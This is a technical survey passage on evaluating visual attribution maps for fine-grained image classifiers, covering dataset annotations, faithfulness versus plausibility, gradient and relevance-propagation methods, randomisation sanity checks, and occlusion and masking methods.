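# Evaluating visual attribution maps without ground truth on fine-grained recognition benchmarks

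## Fine-grained recognition, its datasets and what an attribution map claims

Fine-grained recognition is the task of telling apart classes that share a body plan, such as bird species, dog breeds or models of car. An ordinary image classifier can use almost any part of the picture to separate dogs from lorries, but much less of the picture helps to separate finer classes. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, give two pairs of dog breeds as examples: the basset hound and the bloodhound have very similar faces but differ in colour, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon share their colouring but differ in the face.

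A classifier outputs a class name without reasons, so researchers compute attribution maps to find out what a prediction rested on. An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to one class score of one model, and people usually view it as a heat map laid over the photograph. Nobody has a record of what the classifier used, so the map can't be checked against one. A glance may be enough to catch a bad map when the classes are coarse, but it rarely is when they are bird species. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, observe that when the object fills the picture, the heat map frequently covers all of it. Such a map doesn't help explain why a network mistook an albatross for a frigatebird. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, show maps that look much alike whether the network names the bird correctly or not.

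### From pixels to a species name

A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3, across its input. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the local pattern matches the filter and low values elsewhere. The first filters respond to edges and patches of colour. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones and may respond to something as specific as a striped crown.

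The grids shrink as the image passes through the network. In *Keypoint Detection with Transfer Learning*, Paul (2021) uses a small network that turns a 224 by 224 image into 1,280 feature maps of 7 by 7. Each cell then corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which can contain the whole head of a distant bird.

What remains is simple arithmetic. Many networks average each of the last feature maps to a single number and then, for each class, compute a weighted sum of those numbers. The sum is the logit, the model's raw score for the class. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

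p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

The prediction is the class with the highest probability. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. With two classes, A and B, the formula reduces to p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(A) − z(B)))). This dependence on differences matters a good deal for attribution because evidence that raises both logits equally, such as the presence of feathers, increases A's logit without changing the prediction.

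Several kinds of map start from a gradient. The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is a list of slopes, one for each colour value of each pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes as that value changes and the others stay fixed. If the slope is 0.5 and the value rises by 0.01, the logit rises by about 0.005. Slopes describe small changes, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of a large one, such as blacking out a wing. Gradients take little compute, however, because one pass backwards through the layers, from the logit to the pixels, yields all 150,528 slopes.

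Every map is also affected by how much of the image each value in a feature map depends on. A value has a position in the grid, but it depends on more than the pixels at that position. The pixels that can affect it make up its receptive field. One layer of 3 by 3 filters gives a field three pixels wide, a second layer widens it to five, and the shrinking steps widen it faster. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that in standard convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 the field covers most or all of the image. They compare ResNet-50 with BagNet, a convolutional design that caps the field at a fixed width, 33 pixels in the version they mainly use.

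A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and in every layer updates each patch's features with a weighted mix of the features of all the patches. Any location can therefore carry information from anywhere in the image from the first layer on, whereas in a convolutional network the area it draws on widens gradually with depth. In a transformer, as in a deep convolutional network, the number stored at the beak's position may partly reflect the wing.

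### The datasets and the people who labelled them

Most of the evidence on fine-grained attribution comes from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered the images through Flickr searches and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to remove the wrong ones. Some of the species, especially sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers.

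The collection is attractive for judging maps because of its labels. Each image has a box around the bird and the positions of 15 parts, such as the beak, crown and tail, each marked as visible or not. It also has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part ("belly colour" alone has 15 options). Each part is annotated with a keypoint, a single point that shows where the wing is, for example, but not how far it extends.

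These labels differ a lot in quality, and the part positions are the best of them. Five workers clicked each part in each image, and Wah and colleagues took the median. Clicking on a beak takes no knowledge of birds. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, gave the same tasks to paid crowd workers and volunteer bird enthusiasts, and the two groups located parts equally well. The crowd workers were worse at identifying species. When they had to pick the right bird out of 37 possibilities, the majority answer of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time.

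CUB has some wrong species labels as a result, though fewer than one might expect, because Flickr's search results were already fairly accurate. Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked the whole collection for Van Horn and colleagues and found 494 wrong labels, a little over 4% of the images. About half of those birds belonged to none of the 200 species. The filtering had also removed an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs of a species, and these tended to be the difficult ones. The same team built a larger alternative, NABirds, with 48,562 images in 555 categories and 11 parts marked on each bird.

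The attributes are much less reliable. A single crowd worker supplied each label, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that one worker may call a belly "red" where another calls it "rufous". That paper replaced the per-image labels with a majority vote within each species, so every crow has black wings whatever the individual photograph shows. It also dropped rare attributes, which cut the 312 to 112. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels match the original per-image labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and on only about 84% when the comparison is restricted to labels the worker was certain of. The vote marks leg colour as present in photographs where no leg is visible. The per-image labels have their own errors, such as body and tail attributes ticked for a picture that shows only a head. When the team trained classifiers on the per-image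 attributes alone, the best of them named the right species 37.5% of the time. Networks do far better from pixels, so the attribute list captures only part of the information that lets them do so.

Stanford Dogs, the other standard collection, contains 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds. Khosla and colleagues took them from ImageNet, the large labelled collection on which most vision networks first train, and supplied breed names and bounding boxes but no part annotations. Nine years later, Biggs, Boyne and colleagues (2020) added keypoints in *Who Left the Dogs Out?*. They sent every image to three Mechanical Turk workers, who outlined the dog and clicked 20 points: three on each leg, two on each ear, two on the tail, and one each on the nose and jaw. The team discarded clicks too far from the mean of the three, averaged the rest if at least two remained, and otherwise marked the point as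 invisible. It then dropped images with few visible points or poor agreement between workers, which left 8,476 for its own experiments.

Papers that use the dogs often give a different number of keypoints. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, describe the dataset as having keypoints for 24 parts. The released file, StanfordExtra, has 24 slots per dog, and Ultralytics' *Dog-Pose Dataset* lists their names. The four extra slots are the two eyes, the withers and the throat, none of which Biggs and colleagues asked their workers to click. In the sample entry that Paul prints, all four contain zeros, the code for a point without a label. Anyone who scores maps against "24 parts" of a dog should check how many of those parts are labelled.

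Two other datasets are common in fine-grained work. Stanford Cars covers 196 car models and provides bounding boxes but no part positions. FGVC-Aircraft covers 100 aircraft variants and also lacks part labels, so on either dataset a map can at most be compared with the outline of the whole vehicle.

Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have trained on some of the test birds. Every image in Stanford Dogs is also in ImageNet. A network that has trained on a photograph could recognise it by its background, and labels of the animal's parts would not reveal that.

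### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An attribution map is a claim about a model, though it is easily mistaken for a claim about a bird. If the map is bright on the beak, the claim is that the beak region mattered to this network's score for this species, whether or not ornithologists also look at the beak.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model used for its output, while plausibility is the degree to which it marks what a person would expect, whether or not the model used it. The distinction comes from work on language systems, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) stresses that an explanation can have either quality without the other. In medical imaging, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a worrying case in which a heat map can sit squarely on a lesion even though altering the lesion barely changes the prediction. Conversely,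 if a network recognises a gull by the sea behind it, a faithful map will highlight the water and look wrong to anyone who expects it to highlight the gull.

Plausibility is a tempting goal because it is easy to measure. People can mark what they expect, and a program can compute the overlap. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to this goal, arguing that the user of an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right.

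Part annotations can test a map's plausibility, but not its faithfulness. A beak keypoint, for example, records where five people clicked to mark the beak in a photograph, without any input from the network. A map can therefore match the annotation perfectly and still be unfaithful, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes of human-drawn regions in general.

Saralajew and colleagues trained a network to score attributes such as wing colour, and built it on BagNet so that they could trace each score to the one 33-pixel patch that produced it. With species-level labels for training, the patch lay near the annotated part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. Scores for body, wing and tail attributes came mostly from the head, presumably because the head identifies the species and the other attributes can be inferred from that. The wing keypoint was therefore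 correct but did not show what the "wing" score depended on.

Attribution maps lack ground truth because there is no agreed rule for reducing an image classifier's millions of multiplications to one score per region, and the word "used" is too vague to determine one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a decision process that nobody can observe directly. That is only partly true of an image classifier, since anyone who has the weights can print every intermediate number.

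### A toy classifier with four regions

To illustrate this looseness, suppose a classifier distinguishes two species, A and B, and divides every photograph into four regions. Each region adds a fixed amount to each logit.

| Region | Adds to logit of A | Adds to logit of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Breast | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

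The classifier predicts A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Removing the breast lowers the logits to 4 and 2 but leaves the probability at 0.88. Removing the head makes both logits 3 and lowers the probability to 0.5, because only the head separates the two species.

Which map is right depends on the question. A map of what built up the score for A should show 3, 2, 1, 0, with a good share of the colour on the breast. A map of why the classifier chose A rather than B should show 2, 0, 0, 0, with the breast dark. Both maps are faithful to the same classifier, and keypoints cannot be used to decide between them. A second classifier could reach the same totals, 6 and 4, from the background alone. On this photograph it would give the same prediction with the same confidence, and the part labels would be the same, but both earlier maps would be wrong for it.

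The toy example is simpler than a real network in that its regions' contributions add up. In a real network, the breast may contribute only when the head has a certain crown, and dividing the credit between them then requires a convention.

Existing methods define "importance" differently, and Zhang and colleagues sort them into four families. Propagation methods trace the class score back through the layers to the pixels. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and measure how much the score falls. Activation methods combine the last feature maps into one, giving more weight to those that matter more for the class. Contrastive and counterfactual methods address the question "why P rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is a rival. They look for the regions that distinguish the two classes or for a change to the image that would make the model predict Q.

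## Propagation methods: tracing a class score back to the pixels

Supporters of propagation methods define a pixel's importance by the network's arithmetic. The network computes a logit through a known series of weighted sums, so following the same weights backwards should show what each pixel contributed. This is hard to dispute for a model with a single layer. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the first input contributes w₁x₁ and the second w₂x₂. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf explain in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) how the argument extends to deep networks. These consist largely of linear layers, so combining the explanations of each layer should explain the whole network.

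The approach needs no altered photographs, and its methods differ mainly in what they do with negative numbers on the way down.

### Gradients, with and without guidance

The simplest map is the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where S is the class logit and x is the image. To get one score per pixel, people usually sum the gradient's absolute values over the three color channels.

To compute the slopes, software starts at the logit and works back through the layers to the pixels. At a linear layer, it multiplies the gradient by the weights. Between linear layers, most convolutional networks apply ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The gradient passes through a ReLU unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive for this image, and otherwise becomes zero.

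Gradient maps tend to look like static. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly disturbed copies of the photograph:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gₙ), where each gₙ is fresh random noise.

Guided backpropagation is a more drastic remedy that adds a second condition at every ReLU, so the signal also stops if it is negative.

| Unit's input on the way forward | Signal arriving from above | Gradient passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
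|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A negative signal means that raising the unit's value would lower the class score. Guided backpropagation discards these signals, which are evidence against the class, at every layer. The resulting map usually looks like a crisp drawing of the animal, but it is no longer the gradient of the logit.

### Dividing up the score

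Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works with shares of the score instead of slopes. It treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until everything has reached the pixels. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight that connects it to unit j above. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2, which add up to 2, and has a relevance of 2 to hand down. The three inputs then get 3, 1 and −2. The fractions always sum to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears between layers.

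In networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (a step that keeps the largest value in each small window), this rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the image, so its maps are just as noisy. Many users prefer a variant called the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions and produces much cleaner maps. It would give the same three inputs 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Two other methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, also use the z⁺ rule.

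### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can miss an input that the output depends on. For example, let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient assigns the input no importance, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, since 2 × 0 is still 0. Similarly, a bird classifier's logit could stop rising once the crown was red enough, and the gradient map would then be dark on a bright red crown.

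Integrated gradients deals with this by collecting slopes along the way from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the photograph:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced blends of the baseline and the photograph, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the photograph minus the baseline. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output. For the same function at x = 2, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 1 would give about 0.16, the proportion of noisy copies that fall below 1.

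### The axioms

The case for trusting these maps rests largely on axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, relies on three:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient violates this in the saturation example.
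- **Completeness.** The scores must add up to S(x) − S(x′). This implies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs, it has to account for the whole change.
- **Implementation invariance.** In the wording of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), attributions must be "always identical for two functionally equivalent networks".

Gradients meet the last requirement automatically, since a derivative depends only on the function. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad also meets it, while LRP does not. To see how LRP can fail, take a network that adds two pixel values, x₁ + x₂, in one layer. With both pixels at 1, the z⁺ rule gives each a score of 1. Another network could first compute 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ in two hidden units, then subtract the second unit from the first. Its output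 matches the first network's for every image, but the z⁺ rule ignores the subtracted unit and splits the relevance of 2 into 4/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂.

Integrated gradients satisfies all three axioms, but the axioms don't determine a single map, partly because they leave the choice of baseline open. With a black baseline, a black pixel, such as one in a crow's plumage, has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of 0 however much the network relied on it.

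The path from baseline to photograph is also a choice. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that any path yields a complete set of attributions. Suppose the class score is x₁x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, a crude model of a bird whose breast counts only when its crown is right. The straight path gives each input 0.5. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the full 1, and the opposite order reverses this. The attributions sum to 1 in every case, as completeness requires.

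Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the path that concentrates the scores most, preferring 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their method, SAMP, approximates this by changing a few pixels at a time, starting with those expected to have the largest effect. The maps are tidier than those of integrated gradients and do better on deletion and insertion scores. But this preference concerns how the map looks, and the network may well rely on features spread over the whole bird.

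### Versions for vision transformers

Transformers complicate relevance propagation because an attention layer multiplies each patch's features by the weights used to mix them, and both the features and the weights depend on the image. A rule for dividing relevance among the terms of a sum does not specify how to divide it between the factors of a product.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the main solutions in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. Attention rollout uses only the mixing weights. If the features used for the final decision take half their content from the beak patch, and the beak patch took a fifth of its content from the wing patch one layer earlier, the wing gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by that route. Rollout adds up the values from all such routes. It doesn't use a class score, so it produces the same map for every species, which makes it a poor fit for fine-grained questions.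 Transformer Attribution starts from the score of one class and propagates positive and negative relevance down through the layers. Generic Attention Explainability extends it to models that combine two kinds of input, such as images and text. Iterated Integrated Attributions extends integrated gradients by integrating over several layers as well as the input.

LRP has also been applied to newer architectures. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes recent use of a variant, LRP-γ, on transformers and on Mamba, which does not use attention. The parameter γ sets how much extra weight positive contributions get, and for large values the rule approaches the z⁺ rule. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead changes the model, presenting HiT, a transformer designed to keep the contributions of the patches separate so that each prediction comes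 with a patch-level map.

### Scrambling the weights

Even a program with no knowledge of the classifier can draw the kind of bird outline that makes a heat map persuasive. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of attribution map with the output of simple edge detectors and found them strikingly similar. They then devised a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

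The test starts with a trained network and its map for one photograph. The experimenter replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map, then does the same for each layer below until every layer is random. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, and the paper's main illustration shows the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, at every step. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal during this process. The team measured the change with rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels' scores, and with SSIM, which compares local structure.

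Replacing the network's trained weights with random ones changed the gradient maps and those of Grad-CAM, a method based on the last feature maps. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map of the junco from the random network as from the trained one, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Randomising one layer at a time and leaving the rest intact gave the same result.

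Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input were harder to judge. The bird remained visible in their maps after the team had randomised several blocks, because both methods multiply gradients by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. The rank correlation stayed high when the team used absolute values, but with the signs kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Displaying these maps as absolute values, a common practice, therefore hides most of the change.

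In a companion experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Such networks can only guess on new images, but guided backpropagation still put positive scores across most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

### Why guided backpropagation draws edges

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation through a network with random weights reproduces the photograph whichever class the map is for. They consider a small image patch y and a large number of random filters w. The forward ReLU keeps only the filters for which w·y is positive, which are those that point roughly the same way as y. Each of these is multiplied by a signal passed back from the layers above,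 which in a random network is as likely to be negative as positive. In the plain gradient, the positive and negative contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative ones, so the remaining filters add up, and the average of many random vectors on the same side as y points along y. This reproduces the patch, and the same process at every position reproduces the whole photograph.

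Small filters matter because rebuilding a small patch takes fewer of them. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a random convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer picture than a network without local connections did with 70,000 hidden units.

After training, the guided map looks more like a sketch of the photograph than a copy. The first layer of a trained network responds mostly to edges, so smooth patches of sky or water drop out. Later layers remove more of the background, leaving mainly the animal's outline and texture. Nie and colleagues found that this filtering hardly depends on the class. Using VGG-16, an older convolutional network, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The two gradient maps differed far more than the two guided maps. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the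 network labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided map barely changed.

Other methods share guided backpropagation's problem. Sixt and colleagues ran the randomisation test on eight methods with modified backward rules, and only DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, passed. LRP with the z⁺ rule failed for a separate reason, which is that the rule amounts to multiplying by one matrix per layer, each with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to turn every starting vector towards the same direction.

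An example with two units per layer shows how this happens. Suppose each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. The map for species A starts as (1, 0) and the map for species B as (0, 1). One layer down they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and nobody could tell from the heat maps which species was which. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Sixt and colleagues obtained practically identical z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Negative relevance can prevent the collapse, but the versions of LRP that propagated enough of it produced rather noisy maps.

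### Objections to the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have read too much into the results of these checks. Several of the team had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the matter, but their objections don't depend on that. Two unrelated random maps share no structure, so their SSIM is close to zero, which is an excellent score on these checks. One method may therefore appear more sensitive than another only because its maps are noisier, and gradient maps are very noisy.

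Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the computation unchanged. The lower layers still respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the lake behind it, and random weights above them mostly preserve that imbalance. By the paper's formula, if the activations in one group are at least five times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, random weights have at most about a 6% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

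They also found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients in a test that blurs the highest-scoring regions and records the fall in the class score. They advise using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map responds to the weights, never to rank methods that pass.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. If a photograph contains one centred object, a random network and a trained one may both yield a map of that object, and the trained network's map may be correct. So they built tasks with a distraction. In one, each image put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed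 by this standard, as did the plain gradient. They concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

Another reply is that scrambling the weights is an odd way to damage a network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the theory of Nie and colleagues to LRP and related methods, and shows that random weights still let the image through. When Zheng and colleagues instead deleted most of the weights in a layer, the maps lost much of their content. So these methods do depend on the upper layers, but random weights serve them as well as learned ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest reading the maps as showing which information reached the decision, not how important each pixel was. That would also explain why the maps do well in blurring tests, since removing pixels that excite many units is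 bound to affect the output.

These replies weaken the test as a way to rank methods, but they do little to help anyone who wants to compare species. The most damaging results for fine-grained work came from intact networks, where the maps for cat and spaniel matched, as did the guided maps for pairs of random classes. Neither the arguments about randomised layers nor the espresso experiment addresses those results. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation can leave out an irrelevant object, but not that it can separate two classes that share an object.

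### Repairs, and what a pass is worth

The randomisation test can be repaired in several ways. Binder and colleagues suggest counting only changes at pixels to which the lower layers respond and excluding whatever passes through the skip connections, though they admit that this would require tailoring the test to each architecture. They also think that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, since it removes the strong activations first. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a 2024 version by Hedström and colleagues that stabilises the results by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. The easiest improvement is to keep the signs. Integrated gradients then passes the test, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found its rank correlation close to zero once the last layer was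 random.

Papers on new methods now routinely report the test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), which computes attributions on wavelets (localised patterns of different sizes) as well as pixels, shows the correlation falling as more layers of a ResNet-18 are reset to their initial values. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports low correlations for HiT and takes them as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong because, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) notes, sensitivity to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Random noise seeded with the network's weights would also pass the test, though it explains nothing.

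A pass also doesn't show whether the map depends on the species. To test that, one can keep the network and the photograph fixed and change only the class. Zhang and colleagues did this in a small experiment on CUB in their path-method paper. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 until it classified more than 98% of the training images correctly, picked five photographs of different species at random, and computed a SAMP map for each photograph with each of the five labels. Of the 25 maps, those for the correct species are clearly the brightest. But the maps for the wrong species also light up, and they acknowledge that their attributions have "not yet fully decoupled from the category".

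Five photographs without a numerical score are weak evidence, and the glow has two possible explanations. The method may be failing to separate the classes, or the maps may be right, since a wrong species can have a high logit for good reasons. In the toy classifier with four regions, species B lost but still collected 4 points from the head, breast and wing, and a faithful map of B's logit would have to show them. Under completeness, if the wrong species' logit is higher for the photograph than for the baseline, the scores must add up to that difference, so some of them must be positive. The grid doesn't show which explanation is correct, because each of its maps explains only one logit.

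## Perturbation methods: hiding parts of the image and watching the score

Perturbation methods hide a region of the image, run the model again and record the change in the output, which they take as a measure of the region's importance. Propagation methods instead calculate importance from the network's internal computations. The simplest perturbation methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any classifier, including one whose weights are secret.

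*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods by three choices: how to remove a region, which output to watch, and how to reduce the results to one score per region. In its notation, D is the set of all regions and u(S) is the output when only the regions in S are visible.

The choice of output can greatly change the map. In the toy classifier with four regions, hiding each region in turn gives scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A's logit, but only the head gets a nonzero score for A's probability.

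### Sliding occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slide a grey square across a photograph and record the probability of the correct class at every position. The score of region i is the fall in the output when the square covers it:

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i).

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with a square sharply lowers the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top prediction becomes "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responds to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class drops most when the square covers a wheel. A region that produces a strong response inside the network therefore doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output.

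Each position of the square requires one run of the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs for a 224-pixel image. The size of the square also affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tests squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide in an appendix and chooses 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. On a small bird, a 35-pixel square can cover the whole head, so the map can't separate the bill from the eye-ring.

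### Random masks: LIME and RISE

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide many regions at once. Their method, LIME, divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random selections of them, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and fits a linear formula that predicts the class probability from the list of visible superpixels. The fit minimises

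Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)²,

where z is an altered picture, f(z) is its class probability, and z′ has a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each grey one. The factor π(z) gives more weight to pictures close to the original. LIME allows only a few non-zero weights in w, ten in the paper's image example, and these weights form the map.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered pictures per map. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. They acknowledge that a linear formula may not fit a very non-linear model, even close to the photograph. The result also depends on which pictures the program draws, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Superpixels are a further problem for bird species because they follow the picture's colours, regardless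 of the classifier. A pale eye-ring may share a superpixel with the cheek around it, and LIME then cannot score it separately.

RISE replaces the superpixels with random masks and the linear fit with an average. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which darkens about half the picture. The score of pixel r is

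S(r) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(r),

where I is the image, Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. In words, a pixel's score is the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some of their maps were still noisy.

RISE scores are good for ranking pixels but misleading as measures of how much each pixel contributes. Suppose we apply RISE to A's logit in the toy classifier and hide each region half the time. The head scores 4.5, its own contribution of 3 plus half of the other regions' contributions. The breast scores 4, the wing 3.5 and the background 3, although the background contributes nothing. Covert and colleagues relate RISE scores to the Banzhaf value, a measure from voting theory that also subtracts the average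 output when the region is hidden. That subtraction would recover the regions' actual contributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

### Searching for the best mask

Instead of averaging over random masks, one can search for a single good one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the visible area a, say 10% of the image, and look for the mask that keeps the logit Φ highest while the rest of the image is blurred:

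mₐ = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x), over smooth masks m of area a.

The method repeats the search for several mask areas and reports the smallest area a at which the logit reaches a chosen level, usually its value for the untouched photograph. An earlier version instead added penalties for large or ragged masks to the objective, so the result depended on how heavily each penalty was weighted. The mask must still be smooth because an unrestricted search tends to find odd pixel patterns that fool the network.

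In one example, the best 15% of a porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole photograph. Fong and colleagues also applied the weight-scrambling test to VGG-16, and their masks changed substantially. However, the method requires a lot of computation. Each search takes 1,600 steps, so the six areas they usually tried require 9,600 forward passes and 9,600 backward passes. A gradient search is also not guaranteed to find the best mask, so a smaller sufficient region may exist.

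The search can also run in the opposite direction, looking for a small region whose removal ruins the score. Korsch, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2023), in *Simplified Concrete Dropout*, do both on CUB. Their two objectives, both to be minimised, are

- **smallest sufficient region:** −s + 0.001 × (number of pixels kept)
- **smallest destroying region:** s + 0.001 × (number of pixels blurred)

where s = log(p / (1 − p)) and p is the probability of the species. With two species, s is exactly the difference between their logits, so evidence that both species share cancels out. Korsch and colleagues simplified the sampling of masks so that small batches suffice. One of their examples takes 30 steps with four masks each, or 120 altered pictures per objective.

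### When the head or the wing would do

Hiding one region at a time fails to detect important regions that can substitute for each other. Suppose the score is 1 if the head or the wing is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Covering either part alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both parts an attribution of 0, although the score depends entirely on them.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, avoids this. It measures what a region adds to every possible set S of the other regions:

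φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

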